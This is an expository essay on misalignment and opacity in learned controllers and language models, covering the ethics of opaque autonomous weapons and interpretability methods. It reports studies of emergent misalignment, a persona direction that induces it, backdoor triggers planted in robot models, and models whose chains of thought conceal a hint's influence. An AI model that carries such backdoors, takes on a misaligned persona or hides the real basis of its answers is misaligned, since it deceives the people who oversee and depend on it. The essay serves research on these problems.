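Networks trained on the same data can turn out differently if they use different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Dubiński and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4.1 from taking on Hitler's identity after training on answers that matched his biography. They trained ten copies on the same data, with an added instruction meant to explain the strange answers away. This worked in nine copies when they were tested without an instruction. But when the researchers told those nine to be funny when role-playing, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

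If one trained copy in ten fails, a developer who trains three has a 73% chance of seeing no failure. Tests of one copy are therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained with the same data and code, so the copy that people will use needs its own tests. Comparing two datasets fairly also takes several runs with each, which is why Paulo and colleagues trained twelve copies.

### How far prediction and retraining help

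These effects are easier to manage than the most alarming examples suggest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment they could measure. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples and also tested with the code-like template. About 0.4% of answers were still misaligned with the template, a large improvement but roughly ten times the rate without it. Retraining Gulati and Raval's vision-language model on good examples substantially reduced its misalignment but did not remove it.

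Prevention is also partly possible. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied a fast new attribution method to all 939,343 examples in a public training set. Removing the 20% whose effect on the network most resembled that of unsafe answers reduced the success of one kind of attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22%, with little loss of ability. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as arithmetic problems told as stories.

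Changing the training method may help less than changing the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how quickly a model learned from bad financial advice, but found no schedule that taught the advice equally well while causing much less broad misalignment. They could, however, use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict 20–50% of the variation in safety scores between questions.

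It is less clear how often ordinary data cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that text written by people caused it only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Zhang and colleagues produced it by training on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Even the most popular answers caused it, though the least popular had a stronger effect. Most of the dramatic results still come from deliberately bad examples that researchers generated with a model.

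### What is known about physical controllers

Emergent misalignment has been found in language models and in related models that also process images, but there seems to be no published test of it in a robot or driving policy. A network like ALVINN, which learned only to steer, was never trained on descriptions of bad conduct and has no broad range of such conduct for further training to bring out. The risk is more plausible for vision-language-action models, because many of them start as networks trained on text and images from the internet. Gulati and Raval's model is of that general kind, but it only answered questions and did not control a machine.

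In 2025, Christopher Agia and colleagues published direct evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters for robots. Their method, CUPID, uses training-data attribution to estimate how much each recorded demonstration helps or harms a robot's success when it acts by itself. In a standard simulated test, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations could match the best results, and real robots showed similar gains. CUPID measured success at tasks, but it could in principle be used to find the demonstrations that teach a robot to pass too close to people.

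Poisoning also works on robot controllers. A 2025 attack called BadVLA planted triggers in vision-language-action models and succeeded in nearly every trial. It had little effect on the robots' performance when the triggers were absent. The attackers controlled the training, so the result points to a risk from a manufacturer's suppliers more than from strangers on the internet.

In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that chance can greatly affect the performance of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average performance differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different training methods.

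## Whether an unexplained decision can be an acceptable one

A manufacturer that can't say why two copies of a controller behave differently usually can't say why either copy made a particular decision. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, so the many people who think the lack of an explanation alone should keep neural networks away from decisions that could get someone hurt need to argue for that view.

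*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a case that is useful for comparing the arguments, given here with a few added details. A neural network watches the cameras outside a government building and flags anyone who seems to be carrying a weapon. It flags an unarmed man, and nobody knows why. A guard checks the video, sees that the man is holding a camera tripod, and lets him walk on. If the same network controlled an armed machine that fired at the people it flagged, the same mistake would kill him.

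Some invented figures illustrate how much the guard contributes. Suppose a million people pass the building each year and 100 of them are armed. The network flags 95 of the armed people and one in 1,000 of the others. It classifies about 99.9% of people correctly, but roughly 1,000 of its 1,095 flags fall on unarmed people. If the guard wrongly upholds one false flag in 20, about 50 unarmed people are stopped each year. Without the guard, all 1,000 would be subject to whatever action the machine takes next. The guard cannot catch the five armed people the network missed, because he checks only the people it flags.

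### Why publishing the weights isn't enough

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and scale. All three could affect the detector. Its manufacturer may keep the program secret, either to protect the business or to stop attackers from learning how to hide a weapon. The guard may not know enough about neural networks to read the program even if he had it. Disclosure would remove the secrecy and education would supply the expertise, but an expert with full access would still face the problem of scale, since the calculation has too many parts, and resembles human reasoning too little, for anyone to follow.

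Suppose the manufacturer publishes every weight. Suppose also that the network consists of units like the one that represented Dancy's stolen book, each of which puts out either zero or a positive number. For any one image, each unit is then either off or on. Given that pattern of units, *s*, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the brightness *x*ᵢ of each pixel:

$$\text{score}(x) = b_s + \sum_i w_{s,i}\,x_i$$

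The formula is exact, and anyone with the weights can work it out. It might show that pixel 40,212 raised the man's score by 0.0003, but not whether the network was responding to the tripod, his coat or a shadow on the wall, because each of those is an arrangement of thousands of pixels that can appear anywhere in the image. The formula also changes whenever a unit switches on or off. With 1,000 units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 302 digits, so the formula for this man may be little help in explaining the next man's score.

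Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help either. If the network does a billion multiplications per image, a person doing one a second would need about 32 years to check a single flag, and would learn only that the computer had multiplied correctly. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, treats opacity as a barrier between engineers and their creation that remains even though they can know every bit of the software.

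Wood and Rebera separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it with enough skill and time but its actual users can't. Frequent retraining makes this worse, because a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, for example because it rewrites its own program during operation and nobody can be certain afterwards which version was running. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

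The claim that a network's decisions cannot be explained even in principle seems too strong if its weights stay fixed. Engineers can rerun any decision, change the image and see what happens. How much more they can learn from the network's internal activity has to be settled by research, not by definition. But whether a decision is impossible to explain or only very hard to explain hardly matters to the man at the gate this morning, because an explanation that takes ten years to find would come too late to help him.

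### Errors that nobody can foresee

Wood and Rebera worry that users of an opaque weapon can't set sensible limits on its use, because they don't know what mistakes it could make. As a general argument against opaque machines, this becomes:

1. Anyone who gives a machine ethically weighty decisions must be able to keep the harm from its errors within acceptable limits.
2. Nobody can limit the harm from errors without foreseeing what the errors might be.
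3. The users of an opaque machine can't foresee its errors.
4. Therefore, nobody may give an opaque machine ethically weighty decisions.

We can set limits on errors without predicting each one, so the claim that limits require foresight is false as it stands. A large enough test on people passing the same gate bounds the rate of false flags, even if nobody can predict who will be flagged next. Engineers can also limit the effects of an error. The guard who checks the video catches mistakes about tripods, coats and shadows, and a machine that can only lock a door can't shoot anyone.

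The argument would also rule out too much, because few complicated machines would be acceptable if unforeseen errors were enough to disqualify them. Héder points out that a car's computer may slow down when it gets hot, so the car may recognise the same scene less well on a hot day. In another of Héder's examples, two self-driving cars differ only in their paint, and the pale grey one has more accidents because pedestrians are slower to notice it. A car that ran on a short, readable program could have more accidents for the same reason.

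The argument does hold where tests don't represent the conditions of use and mistakes are irreversible. At the gate, the cameras stay put and the crowd is much the same from week to week. An armed machine on a battlefield faces smoke, unfamiliar clothing and an enemy who is trying to fool it, so the false-flag rate measured at the gate may not hold there. Engineers who lack relevant tests normally rely on their understanding of how the system works. If they knew that the detector responded to the shape of a gun barrel, they could reasonably guess how it would behave in smoke. They can't do this with an opaque detector, so opacity is most harmful where testing is weakest.

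### Accuracy as a substitute for explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, proof that something works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also done a great deal of harm by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, and they gave up the theory only after a series of clinical trials showed it was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else from it.

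The argument is strong when applied to the gate. If an explainable detector caught no more weapons but made twice as many false flags, another 1,000 unarmed people a year would be suspected so that the rest could have an explanation. That is a serious drawback when the response to a flag is dangerous.

But London's argument depends on testing the right thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the network to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals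 wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers knew about it because a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned the pattern as one of its rules.

A clinical trial comparing patients treated with and without the network's advice could also have revealed the problem, though it might have harmed some patients. London's examples of good evidence are mostly trials of this kind, which measure what happens when people act on a recommendation. Such trials are harder to arrange for learned controllers. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but retraining changes a network, so the results of an earlier trial may no longer apply. Patients also agree to take part in a trial, whereas pedestrians and the people in front of a weapon don't.

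Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge of lethal prejudice in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this preference into account because a more accurate tool saves nobody if doctors don't use it. Their argument assumes that a professional reads the output before anything happens, so it applies to the guard but not to the armed machine. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman also separates those two situations, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

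### Reasons that people can contest

Even a very accurate detector may wrong the people it mistakes for attackers if nobody can tell them why. The argument runs:

1. People whom a decision seriously harms are owed reasons that they can check and dispute.
2. An opaque machine can't supply such reasons.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to let an opaque machine make decisions that seriously harm people.

Suppose the guard upholds the system's flag and has the man with the tripod arrested. If the man asks why and is told only that the system flagged him, he has nothing to dispute, but if the guard says, "I took that for a rifle," the man can show him that it is a tripod.

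John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan objected in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that requiring a network to reveal its inner workings holds it to a standard people don't meet. People can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons don't reveal the brain processes that led to it. They are often wrong about their own motives and make up a respectable account afterwards. A loan officer may dislike an unshaven applicant within seconds, then sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for the decision. Nobody requires a scan of the loan officer's brain, so Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to treat a network's inner workings as the ideal explanation.

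Psychologists have some evidence of the double standard. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people may be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The inference is the doubtful part of that argument. If judges are also opaque, perhaps people should ask more of judges, and engineers can redesign a network far more easily than anyone can change how a judge thinks. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also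 defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

People's reasons are useful even when they describe the brain badly, because a stated reason commits the speaker to a claim others can test. If a guard says he stopped a man for reaching under his coat, anyone can check the video and ask why the guard ignored the next three people who did the same. The man can challenge the reason even if the real cause was something else, such as his race, and the comparison with the other three may expose that cause. If a system flags him without giving a reason, he has no stated reason to challenge in this way.

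An institution can provide the missing reason without explaining the network's inner workings. For example, it could allow guards to stop people only when they can see an object that might be a weapon for themselves. The network's flag would then direct the guard's attention, and the guard could give a reason for the stop that the person stopped could dispute. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a list of weights would be a poor substitute for such a reason.

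People can easily contest some decisions without being given reasons, because the facts can be checked. The man can open his bag to show what is in it. If the detector flagged people for hostile intent, he would have no similar way to disprove the flag, and the guard couldn't check it against the video. An opaque prediction of what somebody will do is therefore much harder to justify than an opaque report of what is in front of the camera, even at the same measured accuracy.

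A human driver who hits a cyclist often has no better explanation than "I didn't see her." A cyclist hit by a robotaxi can reasonably demand more from the company, including why it considered that risk acceptable and what it has changed since. The company can explain much of this by describing its tests and choices, even if it doesn't know why the network steered as it did.

### Using a model that people can read

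The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that developers often don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. In 2019 she argued that they should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, distinguish the two approaches. An interpretable model makes its decisions with a function that people can read. In explainable AI, the black box still makes the decisions, and a readable function approximates its outputs.

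Rudin objects that the approximation must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect one could replace the black box. If it matches the detector on 90% of the people flagged, it misdescribes the detector's behaviour for 100 of every 1,000. Even when the outputs match, the approximation may have relied on different features, so the man might be told about his tripod when the network had responded to his coat.

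Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues used records from Florida to train a model that fits into one sentence. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Defendants can see which part applies to them and correct an error in their record. They can also object that the rule counts their youth against them, a serious objection that the secret formula would have hidden.

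When a readable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box, and people should use the readable one. But the strongest evidence for equal accuracy comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of offences, and a system that works from camera images must first extract such facts. Engineers could have a network list the objects in the image and let a readable rule decide which objects justify a flag. The public could then debate the rule, but the part that mistook a tripod for a rifle would be as opaque as before. Rudin's group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples. These could show a guard which rifle the tripod resembled, but a network still computes the resemblance.

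*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that after-the-fact explanations, even approximate ones, can help doctors understand a black box and make teams of doctors and machines more accurate. That is plausible at the gate, where the guard can look at a highlighted tripod and judge for himself, but no guard checks the highlight before the armed machine fires.

### Acting for the right reasons

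Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons on grounds that better accuracy wouldn't remove. Their central argument is roughly:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons.
3. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, however well it chooses its targets.

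Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the example of a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, although his outward conduct is faultless. They would also be uneasy about sending a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons, and Purves and colleagues think a machine is similar to the sociopath. On the theories of action they discuss, acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the action, and they hold that machines have no such attitudes.

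The same article also uses particularism to argue against machines. The philosopher John Danaher replies in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that machines can learn from examples instead of rules. This reply does not refute the argument about right reasons, because a network that had learned to pick out the right targets might still have no reasons of its own.

That argument doesn't depend on opacity, because a machine running ten readable lines of code wouldn't act for reasons either, and a full explanation of the detector wouldn't give it any. Opacity matters in a narrower way, when people try to trace a machine's choice to human reasons. The programmers' reasons are plain when a machine follows a readable rule to fire only at incoming missiles, but when a network picks out a man, nobody can show that any human reason, good or bad, lies behind the choice.

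Danaher gives an example in which insisting on right reasons leads to more harm. A human soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier means 15 more wrong targets. It would be hard to justify that to those fifteen by citing the soldier's good motives. Purves and colleagues accept much of this. They don't call for an absolute ban, and they allow that significantly better conduct by a machine could outweigh their objection.

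Simpson (2024) goes further in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calling the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers using autonomous weapons to preserve life, and a machine without reasons can't kill out of hatred or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make the related objection that a machine can't grasp the value of a human life, so using one to kill disrespects the person it targets.

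The objection about respect seems more promising, because it concerns how people treat the target and doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. Neither objection applies strongly to most of the decisions learned controllers make. For example, a cyclist who gets a wide gap is just as safe whether or not the car gave it for a reason.

### Human judgement in place of an explanation

Wood and Rebera accept that opacity is a serious problem but think that trained human judgement can make up for much of it. Experienced people notice morally important facts that no one told them to look for. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, for example, while a person sees that he is bathing and hesitates to kill him. Wood and Rebera argue that people can apply the same sensitivity to the machine. An operator can get to know a system as a handler knows a dog, learning from small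 cues when it is reliable and when it is near its limits.

They also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should consider one only when she expects that doing everything herself would exhaust her judgement before the important decisions are over, and when readable systems and other people can't relieve her. If she can handle an enemy's current movements but not a second front as well, she might let an opaque system sort surveillance images or launch interceptors at incoming missiles. Superiors should withhold the system from any commander who lacks the self-knowledge to make this choice.

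This works well for the guard, who doesn't need to know why the network flagged the man as long as he can look for himself. It works less well if he stops looking properly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is likely to get worse as the machine improves. If only one flag in 100 were false, a guard might go weeks without finding a mistake and begin to approve flags by habit. With the figures used here, about ten flags in eleven are false, so he may instead dismiss the real one. Wood and Rebera recognise automation bias and present good judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones.

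Some of their reasoning is weaker. They say that if human sensitivity could be codified, it would probably have been coded into the machines already. Like Purves and colleagues, they overlook the possibility of machines learning from examples. They also suggest that a commander who delegates tasks to an opaque system should have used up almost all her capacity for judgement by the end of the day, since otherwise she has delegated too much. That would discourage lazy delegation, but it would leave her almost none in reserve if the machine did something unexpected.

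Their position is hardest to defend in the case of the autonomous weapon. Once it is out of contact, nobody sees the man with the tripod, so nobody can notice that he is harmless. The commander makes her decisions earlier, when she chooses where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. She can keep it away from towns, but she cannot judge in advance whether a particular man it encounters is harmless.

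A commander may also have little chance to develop the intuition that Wood and Rebera rely on. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only where the situation is regular enough to learn and they get feedback on their mistakes. A dog handler sees the dog every day, but a commander may never find out whom a distant weapon killed by mistake. The next software update may also change the weapon's behavior so much that she has to learn it again.

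Wood and Rebera advise that someone in this position shouldn't deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. Someone who understands only a little should confine it to a small area, a short time and cautious settings. One of their examples of a limited task is defence against incoming missiles and unmanned aircraft. An interceptor can still hit the wrong thing, such as an airliner, but a commander can reduce that risk by closing the airspace. She has no comparable way to clear a street of everyone the network might classify as armed.

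## What inspecting the network can establish

A commander could set better limits on an armed detector if its makers could tell her what it responds to. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by examining what a network computes internally. They can look for patterns that accompany a decision, but changing a pattern and checking whether the decision changes too gives much better evidence that the pattern affects it.

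### Saliency maps

A saliency map takes one image and gives each pixel a score for how strongly it affects the network's output. In the simplest version, the score is the size of the slope

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. For the detector that flagged the man with the tripod, these slopes are just the sizes of the pixel weights in the exact formula for that one image. The map adds no information to the formula, but it makes the arrangement of the weights visible. A bright patch over the tripod would suggest that the detector had responded to it and not to the man's coat.

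Such a map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. This left the network unable to recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. Maps of the plain slopes did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. A guided backpropagation map would therefore highlight a tripod's sharp edges even if the detector had responded to something else. A map that passes the test can still mislead, because slopes describe the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, and removing the tripod would change thousands of pixels by a large amount.

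In 2017, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia tested their maps more directly, on a network that steered a car. The maps highlighted lane markings and the edges of parked cars. When the researchers shifted only the highlighted parts of the image sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the rest had much less effect. The network was therefore using the highlighted parts, although the test couldn't show whether it distinguished a parked car from a wall.

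### Probes

A probe is a small model that reads a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. To build one for weapons, engineers record the activations *h* for many images, label each image according to whether it contains a weapon, and fit the weights *w* and *b* in

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups. That information may concern something that merely accompanies weapons, such as uniforms. A probe that fails doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the layer may hold it in a form too complicated for this formula.

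A network may not use a fact that a probe can read from its activations. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could easily read the instruction from the activations of five vision-language-action models, but four of the five relied mainly on the camera whenever the scene alone made the task clear. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.2% of attempts with the correct instruction and 96% with none. In another group, where the scene left the goal open, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12% without the instruction. Finding "leave the knife alone" in a robot's activations therefore wouldn't establish that the robot would obey the instruction.

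### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the facts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for meaningful patterns without labels. It is useful because a single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding an activation *x* from a long list of directions *u*ᵢ:

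$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Its training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. After training, nearly all the α values for any one activation are zero. The few directions with nonzero values are the features active at that moment, and someone then has to work out what each one means.

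A person usually names a feature by looking at the cases where it is most active and writing down what they have in common, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there. Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter method on robot policies. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and if the name also held in recordings they had not used to choose it.

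Their system, MIND, uses these features to explain failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early closure. The named features also detected failures slightly better than the full activations did. For π0.5, the chance that a failing run scored higher than a successful one was 0.991 with the named features and 0.988 with the full activations, and the named features produced half as many false alarms. A language model turns the list of features into a sentence, so anyone checking an explanation should go back to the list.

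A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still lose information the network needs to control a robot. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions in which it prepares its movements. The autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation, but when they put the reconstructions back into the network, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

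The choice of method also affects how general the features seem. Earlier in 2026, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. The rest were active only in a narrow set of scenes or recordings. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to averaging and naming by hand, and they found many general features without either. But their own method can name only what is on its list, so with a list about grippers and bowls it could not identify a feature for a frightened child.

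### Removing and adding features

The best evidence that a feature affects behaviour comes from changing the feature and leaving everything else alone. If *u* is a direction of length one, the formula for removing it from an activation *h* is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

With *h* = (2, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), for example, *u* · *h* is 2, so *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along *u*. To remove several directions at once, researchers put perpendicular directions of length one into the columns of a matrix *Q* and calculate

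$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Adding a feature is simpler, since *h*′ = *h* + α*u* for a chosen strength α. The direction *u* can come from an autoencoder or from a probe's weights. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses a classifier's weights in this way to help trained robot policies cope with altered tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the names they gave to OpenVLA's features by fixing one feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same strength didn't steer the arm. This is strong evidence that the policy uses those features to move the arm, at least for simple movements.

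Grant and colleagues replaced much more than one feature in π0.5. They recorded the model's activations during one task, then wrote them over its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on nothing.

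The researchers conclude that the activations specify places in the workspace rather than objects. The experiment alone doesn't quite prove this, because at every step they overwrote activations in the part of the network that generates movements. If those activations were already close to finished motor commands, replaying them would repeat the path whatever the rest of the network represented. But the conclusion fits how the robot behaves when its activations are left alone. In other researchers' tests, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes to the objects' positions. A robot that reaches for a place rather than an object is dangerous if someone's hand is now there.

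### A direction that controls bad conduct

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) applied the same operations to emergent misalignment, the broad bad conduct that can follow narrow training. Nadaf began with an open language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted a few directions that captured most of this difference and together form the persona subspace. The directions for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

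Nadaf then trained the model on risky financial advice. After ordinary training, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, none of 2,100 answers was misaligned, even though Nadaf had stopped removing it before the test. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the main persona direction to the untouched model caused misalignment when the addition was strong enough. At 10% of the activations' typical size, no answers were misaligned, but 5.6% were at 20% and 45.4% were at 30%. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

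This is good evidence that the subspace helps to cause broad misalignment in this model. It is weaker evidence that developers could remove bad conduct without side effects, because the risky financial advice also fell from 90.2% of relevant answers to zero. The intervention may have stopped the model from learning the harmful lesson at all, or from portraying any bad character. The random subspace also probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair.

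The effect depended on both timing and method. Removing the subspace after training cut misalignment by only about a third, and three attempts to edit it out of the trained weights failed. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt on a smaller model. Pushing the activations away from a persona direction during training raised that model's misalignment from 24% to 51%.

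A direction from one model can be useless or harmful in another, even if both started as the same network. Li and colleagues compared copies of a model after giving each copy different harmful training. The misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The cosine between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

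The two studies are compatible. Nadaf found a shared direction in three trained copies, but all three had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for that kind of data. Nadaf's subspace did cover code before training, but the removal experiment used financial advice. A company that bought a ready-made "misalignment filter" would therefore have to test it on its own model, which the filter might make worse.

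### A policy that people can read

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a policy in a form that people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input, that ends in an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains such trees by reinforcement learning. In one task, a weak car has to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The main rule in SYMPOL's tree is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed.

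The advantage of a readable policy was clearest in a maze where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this maze every time, but its decision tree showed that it had only learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. The tree had no rule for finding the goal, so anyone reading it could predict goal misgeneralisation without running a test. The agent did get stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks failed in the same way, but the problem was not visible in their weights. After training with random positions, the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

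The table shows how much reward is lost by making controllers readable. It gives average rewards over 25 test runs, and higher is better, so −191 beats −323. The last column is for larger trees that copy a trained neural network.

| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −80 | −75 |
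| Driving out of a valley | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Steadying a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Crossing a maze with lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |

The loss in performance is negligible in three of the tasks, and in the maze the tree does better than the network. But the loss is very large for the spacecraft, where a score of 200 is the usual standard for success. Copying a network into a tree also reduces performance a lot on the pendulum, which supports Rudin's objection to readable approximations. A SYMPOL tree doesn't have this problem because it is the policy itself rather than a copy of a network.

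These trees had about 50 nodes on average, and their inputs were a few meaningful facts, such as a speed or the contents of a neighbouring square. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text. A robotaxi that used such a model would therefore still need a neural network to interpret its camera images.

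### Whether stated reasons match the computation

Language models can give reasons for their answers, often in a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. To test whether this text reflects what drove the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

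*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve openly available models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted them better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

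*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that a model's written reasoning carried a hint's influence to the answer even when it never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning may have been incomplete rather than invented. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't perform well without it, but that models can also keep writing long after the answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning to test whether it constrained what followed, and found that its role depended on the task's difficulty.

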